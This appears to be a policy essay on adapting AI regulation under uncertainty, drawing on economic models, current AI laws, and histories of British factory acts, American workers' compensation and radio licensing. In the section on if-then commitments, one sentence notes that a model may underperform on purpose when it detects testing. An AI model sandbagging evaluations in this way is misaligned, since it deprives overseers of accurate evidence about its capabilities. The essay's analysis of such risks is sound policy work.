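Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a problem that neither model covers, in which the developer knows more than the regulator. The developer learns privately about its technology's dangers as it goes along, and nobody can unlearn what it discovers. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would like, perhaps because other people would bear much of the damage. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how soon, or whether it will learn anything.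 Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule whose worst-case result is best for the regulator.

They propose a fixed fee for entering the field and a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, the fee is the same however much research the developer does, so the developer has no reason to ignore bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. The limit is for a developer that is optimistic enough to continue when society would want it to stop. Suppose that with each further step the developer gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 3 if it is not, while society gains 1 or loses 19. The developer continues as long as it thinks the probability of danger is below 25 percent, but society would want it to stop at anything above 5 percent. After a few years without accidents, the developer's estimate falls from 20 percent to 10, which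 is still twice as high as society should accept. A tax on each step would help at first, but a constant tax eventually becomes too low if society's losses grow faster with every step than the developer's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that is also learning should loosen or tighten the limit as its own estimate of the danger changes. It should not move the limit just because the developer has become more confident, so it needs enough expertise to form its own estimate.

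Planning for the worst case may give up a lot of progress in more likely cases. The model also assumes a single developer whose progress the regulator can observe exactly. Outsiders can't easily see how far a real AI company has gone, and a limit that binds only American companies might push research to other countries.

### Which decisions can wait

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already described the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. It warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm, and described two responses that governments and companies were developing. Some measures take effect only when new evidence of danger appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer may release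 it under the first kind of measure but not under the second.

By the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues could report an example of the stricter approach. Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies took this step without waiting for a disaster, though they still released the models with the risk unresolved.

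Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that industries, including tobacco, have demanded such standards to delay regulation. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study AI's risks. They think Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more.

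The timing example shows how much such evidence could be worth. If the legislature knew today whether AI was harmful, it would adopt the rule only if it was needed, for an expected gain of 12. If its only alternative is a permanent rule, that knowledge is worth 7. If it can adopt a rule and repeal it later for a loss of 2, the knowledge is worth only 1.4. So a government that finds it hard to repeal laws has more reason to invest in early research than one that can change them easily.

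Critics of early rules worry most about their side effects. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that liability would be extended. Uncertainty about the law may have been enough to deter inventors. In the policy paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects companies to design their products around the legal categories, so that a rule may move harm elsewhere instead of preventing it. Paz does not measure how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to check what companies do after a law takes effect.

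Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also oppose drastic measures, but for a different reason. They expect AI, like electricity or the internet, to have its largest economic and social effects over decades. Like the RAND review, they separate invention from products and everyday use, and they think each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. If they are right, strict controls meant for superhuman AI would themselves do harm. For example, keeping advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society depend on a small number of systems that could fail.

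They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. Stronger computer security, for example, would help whether an attack came from a teenager, a foreign state or a runaway AI system. Such measures do well in the timing example because society loses little, or even gains, from them if AI proves mild.

The case for resilience is weaker for disasters from which nobody recovers, and it also depends on having enough time. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since a person may use a chatbot every week without changing how her company works. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is a more serious challenge, but it concerns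 invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come after invention.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a much faster course, in which AI takes over AI research and compresses decades of progress into years. They argue that people shouldn't put all their effort into making superhuman AI safe and leave the other problems to it, because several kinds of decision can't wait. They accept that some tasks can be left to AI. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that an AI system will soon find much faster.

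Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more advanced systems that came later. Other decisions set precedents. Countries are now forming norms about autonomous weapons that could affect how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

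Some preparations take a long time, however good the available advice is. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty. Political leaders usually serve for years, so today's elections may decide who is in office when superhuman AI arrives. Finally, rivals can agree to share power only while they don't know who will win, which is why the two parties in the prize example had to split it in advance.

Their list is a useful test even for someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming. A government can safely put off a decision if the problem will come late, nobody is setting a precedent in the meantime, and the government could act quickly once the problem appeared. It could often wait to set technical standards for AI systems that don't exist yet, but not to train the officials who will have to judge those systems, because training takes years.

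The United Kingdom has waited longer than most. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces its approach to 2016, when a parliamentary committee wanted further study before regulation. Later governments left AI to existing regulators, such as those for broadcasting and finance, and told them to regulate lightly. After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up an institute to study AI's dangers and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced AI, but its September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no bill to do so.

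The country put that time to use, because its AI Security Institute is now one of the few public bodies able to test the most advanced models. But the government never said what evidence would be enough for it to act, so it could always justify waiting longer. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator for the most advanced AI. It would apply broad principles and could reinterpret them as the technology changed.

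### Building revision into a rule

A legislature can make a law easier to correct by adding, for example, a review date or a sunset clause. A review date requires someone to examine the law after a certain time, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it. A sunset clause ends the law on a certain date unless the legislature renews it.

That difference matters a great deal if the legislature is often deadlocked. Suppose that in the timing example, the legislature acts only 30 percent of the time once the truth about AI is known. With a review date, the rule stays in force if AI is harmful, but it usually also survives if it is unnecessary, and the expected result is about 6.7. With a sunset clause, an unnecessary rule expires automatically, but a necessary one usually expires too, and the expected result is only about 1.8. If the legislature acts 90 percent of the time, the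 choice hardly matters, because the expected results are about 10 with a review date and 9.3 with a sunset clause.

Sunset clauses make more sense where the greater danger is a law that outlives its purpose, as with emergency powers. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later extended the deadline briefly and then made 14 of the 16 permanent. A deadline can force a debate without producing much change. By contrast, the ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that Congress passed in 1994 for ten years lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents never had to win a vote for repeal.

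Countries use similar devices in treaties. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 international agreements. She argues that governments design treaties around the particular problems they face, and that they are more likely to limit a treaty's duration or include a way out when they are uncertain about its consequences. One of her main examples is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Italy and some other countries did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the treaty would work, so the negotiators gave it an initial term of 25 years from 1970. In 1995, having seen how it worked, the members extended it indefinitely.

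An escape clause lets a member suspend its duties under certain conditions without leaving the treaty. Under the world trade agreement of 1947, a country could restrict imports that were seriously injuring one of its industries, but its trading partners could then withdraw benefits of similar value. The economist Peter Rosendorff and the political scientist Helen Milner have argued that an escape clause works only if a government must give something up to use it, because otherwise every government facing complaints from an industry would use it.

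An agreement among AI developers to delay risky models might need an escape clause in case an outsider released an equally capable one. Without it, cautious developers might refuse to sign. But if a developer could use the clause merely by claiming that an outsider was catching up, all of them would soon make that claim. The agreement could instead require the developer to show inspectors its evidence and accept closer monitoring while it used the exemption.

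If-then commitments specify in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release it without specific safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

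Such commitments suit people who disagree about the future. An optimist who puts the chance of such a model at 5 percent expects the promise to impose almost no burden, and a pessimist who puts it at 60 percent expects it to matter a great deal, so both can support it. Agreeing on what counts as the evidence is difficult. A test result may be ambiguous, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. A company can also rewrite its own commitment when the condition is about to be met, but would find it harder to change a law.

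Transparency duties require companies to publish their safety plans, report accidents or disclose test results. They are usually cheaper to comply with than limits on what a company may build, and they give a government information it needs to improve its other rules. California adopted this approach in 2025, after Bommasani and colleagues examined the evidence dilemma for its governor. The state's law on the most advanced AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, because a definition such as "large developer" can quickly become outdated.

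None of this is much use unless officials understand what they receive. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024 about how to keep AI law relevant as the technology changes. The experts largely agreed that implementation and enforcement mattered more than a law's scope or technical details. Few worked in industry, and all had agreed to answer a survey on AI governance, so the study is better evidence of how policy specialists think than of what works. Still, the findings fit Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument that a regulator should adjust its limits to what it knows.

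### Europe's delay and Illinois's late start

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes several procedures for revising it. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and it can amend the list without a new law. But the most important revision so far was made outside these procedures.

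The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In July 2026 the Union postponed them with a separate law, the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Ojanen and colleagues, writing while the Omnibus was still a proposal, described it as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition.

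Both explanations may be true. If the standards really were missing, enforcing the duties on time would have imposed costs without much benefit, and postponing them was a sensible correction. But the law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the first deadline. Companies that had spent money preparing were worse off than those that had gambled on a delay, so more companies may take that gamble next time. The same law also responds to a harm that had become much more visible. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

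The delay also changed less than a repeal would have. The duties will still begin in December 2027 unless their opponents get another law passed. Most of the postponed rules concern particular uses of AI, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Europe would therefore have some rules in place if the most capable systems suddenly advanced.

Illinois planned from the beginning to start its audits of AI developers late, in 2028. This was reasonable because few people yet know how to audit a company that builds advanced AI, and an audit that merely checks paperwork could create false confidence. The delay gives auditors time to learn and the legislature time to correct the requirements. It may also have made the law easier to pass, as with the delayed pay rises that Vermeule describes, because nobody could be sure which companies would be leading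 by 2028.

But whether that date is early enough depends on how fast AI advances. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is roughly right, Illinois will have its audits long before AI can outperform professionals in every desk job. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, the first audits will come after the period when they would have been most useful. Illinois could have covered both possibilities by requiring audits from 2028 or as soon as a developer's models reached a specified ability, whichever came first. This would have needed a reliable test of that ability, but even an imperfect test would have protected better against rapid progress than a date alone.

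### Easy to revise, easy to weaken

One objection to revisable rules is that the people who want to weaken them have the most reason to attend every review. An AI company may have billions of dollars at stake and can pay lobbyists for as long as necessary. The public benefits from the rule but has many other concerns, and if the rule is working, there may be no accidents to remind people of the danger.

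In the timing example, the repealable rule was worth 10.6 because the legislature repealed it only when AI was mild. Suppose that lobbyists can also get it repealed when AI is harmful, and that nobody replaces it. If they have a 20 percent chance of success, the rule is still worth about 8.1. At about 44 percent, it is worth only 5, the same as the permanent rule. So the repealable rule is still better when the risk from lobbying is moderate, because the legislature can correct mistakes, but a legislature that lobbyists control would do better to pass the permanent rule.

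That comparison assumes that permanent rules last, but few do. The European Union postponed its high-risk duties even though it had not made them temporary. A government can also leave a strict law untouched and stop paying the inspectors. An open review, in which officials must publish their evidence, may make it easier to see who is weakening a rule and why.

Legislators can also make a rule easy to strengthen, as the Montreal Protocol's cuts were, but harder to weaken. An AI law could let an agency tighten a safety threshold immediately but require independent evidence to relax it. This approach would be a mistake if the original rule was far too strict, as American scientists came to believe their early guidelines for recombinant DNA research were. It is more suitable when the harm the rule is meant to prevent would be irreversible but the effects of excessive caution could be reversed.

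Revision is also less dangerous if it covers only the details. A legislature could set in law the duty to test dangerous models and decide who has to pay for the damage they do, but leave the list of tests to an agency. The tests will certainly need updating, but companies could not use each update to reopen the question of whether they have to test at all. But the line between details and principles is not always clear. If an agency raises the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, it can exempt every existing model without any change to the law.

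A rule may be adopted only if it comes with a promise of revision. Some countries would not have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for an unlimited time. The office workers who feared a labour-market reform might accept a trial period with a guaranteed second vote, although the prospect of repeal would also discourage them from retraining. Similarly, companies must decide whether to hire safety staff for a rule that may lapse. A trial should therefore last long enough for people to adapt, and a government could promise to compensate anyone who invested in complying with a rule that it later repealed.

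For now, the greater risk in AI agreements is that the parties will abandon them too easily, but this may change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could enforce treaties between states, perhaps by controlling part of their armed forces, and that such treaties might last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. Governments that struggle to trust each other would find such enforcement attractive, but they would have to decide when they signed whether to include an end date or a way out, because they might be unable to add one later.

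## Industrialisation: British factory laws and American workers' compensation

Industrial machinery offers two earlier tests of these arguments, because it changed people's work long before anyone could tell who would gain. Britain passed its first factory law in 1802 but did not limit women and teenagers in textile mills to a ten-hour day until 1847. American states moved much faster on workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, count 43 states that adopted it between 1911 and 1921.

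### A misleading success

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Workers rioted against the machines in 1779, but cheap yarn created so much work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home, that people who had lost spinning jobs soon found others. During these years, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

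*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how economists drew a general lesson from this experience. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, believed that machinery would help workers. In 1817 John Barton wrote to him arguing that it could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and two years later he repeated much the same view in the House of Commons.

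Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, less than factory workers earned. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main book and admitted that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' poverty probably changed his mind, since he had entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief, but nobody has found a record of when he changed it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors give the chapter a milder reading, in which Ricardo still expected the demand for labour to rise in the long run.

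Ricardo's generation did not act because one good example had made them too confident, not because they were uncertain. An economist who admitted to not knowing what the power loom would do might have taken Barton more seriously.

The handloom weavers could not foresee the collapse of their wages either. Their number grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, so people were still entering the trade while its wages collapsed. Weaving was easy to learn, and Lancashire offered few other jobs. This crowding may explain part of the collapse, since Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 11,000 factory weaving workers in 1820, which seem too few to have halved the pay of 240,000 others on their own.

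### Machine-breaking and laws without inspectors

In 1808 the weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the Commons refused. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and until 1824 workers who joined together to demand higher pay were breaking the law.

From 1811, groups who called themselves Luddites smashed machines in the Midlands and the north of England. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men for murder and other crimes connected with the movement.

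Parliament was more willing to protect children, because even people who opposed any interference in contracts could see that a child of eight was in no position to bargain. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours of work a day and required some schooling. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the father of the future prime minister, proposed it.

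The Act mainly covered poor children whom parishes had sent away to work. Steam engines soon allowed owners to build mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. The Act did not apply to these children. Magistrates were supposed to appoint local visitors to check the mills, but many never did, and a visitor might well be a friend of the owner. An 1819 law covered all children in cotton mills but again provided no inspectors.

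### How riots affected the 1831 election

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to burn haystacks and destroy threshing machines. The unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England over the following months. It became known as the Swing riots, after the mythical "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Troops suppressed the riots, and the government hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia as convicts.

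The riots coincided with a dispute over how Parliament was elected. The rules had barely changed in almost two centuries. Manchester and most other large industrial cities had no members, while in some decayed towns a landowner effectively chose the member. The Whig party wanted a limited reform and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 a reform bill passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301, and the Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for an election, hoping for a safer majority.

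Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, examined whether the riots affected the 1831 election. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won. They controlled for earlier election results and local differences in population, jobs and corruption. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the reformers' share. The overall share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say that, on this estimate, the riots explain about half of that increase, although their figures come to slightly under 40 percent.

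Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. Aidt and Franck therefore used the fact that the riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. A constituency's travelling distance from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it experienced but, they argue, did not otherwise affect how it voted. This method gives an effect about five times as large, enough to account for all of the reformers' gain. The riots also do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. But once Aidt and Franck allow for latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks only weakly predicts riots, so the smaller estimate is safer.

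Aidt and Franck think that voters who had seen riots nearby began to fear a revolution and supported a limited reform to prevent it. These voters had not come to want to share power with farm labourers, who got no vote from the reform and had not clearly asked for one. The riots made it seem dangerous to leave things as they were, and rapid AI progress might do the same for office workers who rely on an old employment law.

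The election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and the Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots. Aidt and Franck believe Parliament would eventually have reformed anyway, but not in 1832. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), a later study of the March vote, they found that peaceful campaigning and mass support also mattered, and that some members backed the bill because their counties would gain seats.

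The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to 4 to 6 percent. Its indirect effects may have been larger. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that people in newly represented areas sent more petitions to Parliament afterwards, partly because they were better organised. A limited reform therefore made further campaigns more likely.

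### Why four inspectors mattered

Many of the new voters were middle-class property owners, including mill owners, so there was no obvious reason to expect the reformed Parliament to regulate mills. Campaigners in Yorkshire and Lancashire wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. This would have shortened many adults' hours too, because they could not run the machines without young helpers. Parliament instead passed the weaker Factory Act of 1833, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to twelve.

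It also created posts for four inspectors, whom the central government appointed and paid. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, question the workers, issue binding rules and fine the owner, but four men could not watch several thousand mills. Owners and parents often lied about children's ages, and inspectors had little way to check them before England began to register births in 1837.

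But the inspectors did not depend on the goodwill of local owners. They regularly reported their findings to the government, so ministers and campaigners could see where the law was failing. In 1844, partly on the inspectors' evidence, Parliament required owners to put guards around dangerous machinery and extended the twelve-hour limit to women. Like the rules that Casper and his colleagues recommend for AI, the inspectorate produced evidence for better laws, even though the limits it enforced were modest.

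The Ten Hours Act of 1847 gave the campaigners most of what they had wanted in 1833, for women as well as for people under 18. Events that had little to do with uncertainty helped them. In 1846 Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners. Manufacturers had campaigned for repeal, and some Tory landowners took revenge by voting for shorter hours. Trade was also so poor in 1847 that many mills were not running for ten hours anyway.

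Some owners evaded the Act by employing women and teenagers in relays, which kept the mill open longer and made it hard for an inspector to tell how long any one person had worked. A court accepted this in 1850. Parliament ended the practice for women and teenagers the same year by fixing the hours between which they could work, but in exchange it raised their daily limit to ten and a half hours. It restored the ten-hour day in 1874. The inspectorate lasted until 1975, when it became part of the new Health and Safety Executive.

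Historians disagree about how much difference the early laws made. Clark Nardinelli has argued that textile mills were already employing fewer young children, because machines had improved and family incomes were rising, and that the 1833 Act only sped up the decline. The economist Howard Marvel has argued that the Act favoured large steam-powered mills by hurting their water-powered competitors, which had to run long hours when rivers were full to make up for dry spells. If they are right, the 1833 limits did less to reduce child labour than their supporters believed. The inspectorate was probably more important, because later Parliaments could give it better laws to enforce.

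### Engels' pause

None of these laws set wages, yet people who draw lessons for AI often credit such institutions with spreading the gains from industry. According to a commentary in Social Europe, for example, shared prosperity emerged as societies built labour laws, public education and social insurance.

Wages lagged behind output for a long time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. If wages had kept up, the average worker would have earned about 30 percent more in 1840. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent while output rose by 90 percent. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth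 century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share that went to owners of capital rose from 20 to over 40 percent. Workers' share had recovered by 1900.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this. He thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly, so that workers gained more than capitalists. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of data, and the four that Acemoglu and Johnson give for real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent. But even Clark's figures show little if any increase until well into the 1810s, and there is wide agreement that wages rose steadily from the later 1830s.

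The reason they lagged is less clear. Acemoglu and Johnson blame both the type of technology and the distribution of power. The early textile machines replaced workers without creating many new tasks, and workers who could neither vote nor bargain together could not claim a share of the profits. They argue that from about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, while trade unions and wider voting rights helped workers benefit from that work. They write of the early machines and factories that "these were choices." They direct the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which says that workers will also need political and bargaining power to share in the gains from AI.

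Mokyr puts more weight on bad luck. War with France raised grain prices, harvests were poor and the population grew at an unprecedented rate, so wages might have stagnated even under much better institutions. In Allen's model, new technology increased the demand for capital and raised profits. Owners invested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital to match the technology. The increase in inequality was "intrinsic to the growth process", and the model can explain why it ended without referring to laws or trade unions.

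The timing supports Allen. Wages were rising steadily by about 1840, but most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Wider voting rights may have kept wages rising, but they cannot have started the rise. Political power is more strongly linked to better working conditions than to higher wages, although Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act before most workers could vote.

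Allen's model explains average wages, but Parliament could have helped weavers before average wages rose. Many of those who lost their living were old or dead by the time wages recovered. In 1815 Parliament could have taxed the mills' profits to support them. Allen's model implies that this would have left owners with less to invest, but profits were growing fast enough to pay for some relief.

### Why American employers wanted a new system

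Around 1900, an injured American worker could usually win damages only by showing that the employer had been negligent. Even then the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known the risks of the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had been careless too.

*The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) explains how this system became less predictable. More people were working in dangerous industries, courts were limiting employers' defences, and unions were persuading legislatures to restrict those defences by law. The number of states with such laws for work outside the railways rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. New York's unions got a law through in 1902, but within about a year the courts had undone most of it. Many injured workers still got nothing, while an employer who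 had always won in court could suddenly face a large award.

These laws were a form of layering. The unions had wanted them to improve their members' chances in court. By about 1910 the laws had helped make the courts so risky for employers that many wanted to leave the system altogether. The unions, disappointed with the laws, had come to want the same.

An example with invented numbers shows why both employers and workers could gain from workers' compensation. Suppose an injured worker has a one in five chance of winning $1,000, and each accident costs the employer another $100 on average in legal and other expenses. The employer pays an average of $300 per accident. The worker receives an average of $200 but will probably get nothing. If the employer instead pays every injured worker $250 and spends $20 per accident on administration, it saves an average of $30 per accident, and the worker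 is certain to receive $50 more than the previous average.

Courts refused to enforce contracts in which workers gave up the right to sue before an accident happened, and 28 states had written the same rule into law. Employers could offer benefits after an accident, but the worker was free to turn them down and sue. Few companies therefore paid much into relief funds. Federal officials examined 461 such funds in 1908 and found that employers contributed to only 140. Unions wanted the law to set the benefits, rather than just allow contracts made before an accident, because a worker bargaining alone might sell the right to sue too cheaply.

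Insurance companies supported the change as long as states did not replace them with public funds. Between 1911 and 1920, their income from workers' compensation policies rose from nothing to $114 million a year, while Fishback and Kantor estimate that insurers lost only $41.5 million in premiums from the old liability insurance.

### Who paid for the benefits

Injured workers received more on average than they had under the negligence system, but many workers paid for the increase through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that lower real wages offset the whole increase in expected benefits for non-union coal miners and much of it for non-union lumber workers. Union members in coal mining and the building trades lost much less. Only about one worker in ten belonged to a union, so employers could pass a good part of the cost on to the rest.

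This explains why employers accepted higher payments but makes the workers' support harder to understand. Fishback and Kantor argue that workers without a union still gained because they had been unable to buy as much accident insurance as they wanted. A family that feared losing its main earner had to save instead, a costly way to prepare for an accident that might never happen. This is plausible, but the workers gained less than the increase in their benefits.

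In Missouri, lawyers who represented accident victims helped to delay a workers' compensation law for years. After a New York court struck down the state's compulsory scheme in 1911, most other legislatures got round the ruling by letting employers choose whether to join, but took away the three defences from any that stayed out. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this gave reluctant parties a selfish reason to take part. Fishback notes that state governments still run the schemes.

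### Whether uncertainty brought the two sides together

Fishback and Kantor compared when states adopted their workers' compensation laws and concluded that uncertainty about liability played an important part. Strong unions and large, productive manufacturers also led states to act sooner. In an article on Minnesota, they report that the severity of a state's "liability crisis" was an important influence on adoption. But the legal changes that made awards less predictable also made them more expensive on average. Employers might have wanted to leave the old system simply because it was costing them more, and the evidence does not fully separate that motive from a desire to reduce uncertainty.

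Even so, uncertainty seems to have had a very different effect in America than in Britain. When power looms ruined the handloom weavers, British mill owners did not share the loss, so they had no reason to insure anyone against it. American employers and workers both faced an uncertain outcome every time somebody was hurt, which gave both a reason to insure. Employers in 1910 knew they would never be the ones injured, so this shared interest did not depend on a veil of uncertainty that hid which side they were on.

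Power also explains much of the difference. An American employer in 1885 was just as unable to predict who would be hurt next, but could usually expect to win in court and so saw little need for a new system. Uncertainty helped reform only after 25 years in which unions and judges weakened employers' position. Similarly, British voters supported reform once the Swing riots made the existing order seem dangerous to them as well as to the poor.

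Both cases are successes, however, so they are a biased sample, and the attempts that nearly succeeded are less encouraging. Britain's handloom weavers asked Parliament for help again in the 1830s. A select committee documented their poverty in detail, but the Commons refused to regulate their wages.

American health insurance offers an even closer comparison. From 1915, many of the reformers who had supported workers' compensation campaigned for compulsory health insurance. Families could predict illness no better than accidents, and illness probably kept them from work for more days. Yet no state adopted the proposal. California's voters rejected it in 1918, and a bill that passed the New York Senate in 1919 failed in the other chamber. Employers did not face lawsuits when workers fell ill, so the law would not have relieved them of any liability. Insurers expected to lose business this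 time, and many doctors feared for their fees. Uncertainty about who would fall ill was not enough to get the law passed, because the groups that could block it were content without it.

An AI developer, like those American employers, might welcome a scheme with fixed payments if courts began to award large and unpredictable damages. Such a scheme could work for misread scans or driverless car crashes, which are common enough for insurers to estimate how often they will happen. But insurers have no experience of AI catastrophes comparable to the long experience American insurers had of workplace injuries by 1910. The threat of a lawsuit would also not worry a developer much if the damage far exceeded what the company could pay.

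## Radio, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA

The people who wrote the first rules for radio, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) had very little experience to learn from, whereas American employers had seen decades of workplace accidents before they accepted workers' compensation. Radio offers the clearest comparison because the United States and Britain adopted it at the same time and built very different institutions around it.

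### How American radio came to depend on advertising

In 1912, when Congress first required licences for radio stations, radio mostly carried Morse code between ships and the shore. The Titanic had sunk that April, and legislators wanted to stop amateurs from interfering with distress calls. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the secretary of commerce issued licences but had no clear power to refuse one.

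Regular broadcasting began around 1920, and by the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 stations. Nobody knew who would pay for them, since anyone with a receiver could listen for free. Manufacturers might run stations to sell more sets, or cities, universities and rich donors might fund them. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, said in 1922 that it was "inconceivable" that the country would let radio drown in advertising. AT&T's New York station began selling airtime that August. Two years later, the magazine *Radio Broadcast* offered $500 for the best plan to pay for programmes, and the winner proposed a federal tax on the vacuum tubes in radio sets.

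Hoover assigned wavelengths, and most stations cooperated, but the courts took this power away. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license every qualified applicant, although he could still choose the wavelength. Then Zenith, a manufacturer whose Chicago station was allowed to broadcast only two hours a week, moved to a wavelength that Canada was using. In 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not punish Zenith, and the Justice Department advised him that he could not control wavelengths at all. About 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and many of them drowned out other stations.

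Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927. The act created a Federal Radio Commission to license stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but did not specify whether advertisers, taxpayers or anyone else should pay for them. Congress gave the commission its licensing powers for only one year, then kept extending them.

The commission made lasting decisions while it was still temporary. In May 1928 it told 164 of the more than 600 stations to show that they served the public interest, and more than 60 stations closed. Later that year it moved most of the others to new frequencies and reserved 40 channels for one powerful station each. Most of these stations belonged to the commercial networks NBC and CBS or became their affiliates, while many college stations were limited to low power or a few daytime hours. By the time Congress made the commission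 permanent, undoing its work would have meant taking channels away from stations with millions of listeners. A rule can therefore have lasting effects even if it, or the agency that made it, is set to expire.

MediaWell's *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy*, a summary of Robert McChesney's 1993 book, describes a broadcast reform movement that earlier historians had almost entirely overlooked. The movement drew on labour, educational and religious groups. Its members thought commercial broadcasting could not meet the needs of a democracy and wanted non-profit stations to have the dominant role. Campbell writes in *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, a review of the book, that the movement's defeat limited the forms American mass media could take for the rest of the century.

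Supporters of non-profit radio came closest to success in May 1934, when the Senate voted on an amendment to reserve a quarter of broadcasting capacity for non-profit stations. It lost by 42 votes to 23, so it would have passed if ten senators had changed sides. The Communications Act of June 1934 replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission and left the commercial system in place. Congress asked the new commission to study the proposal, and in January 1935 the commission advised against it.

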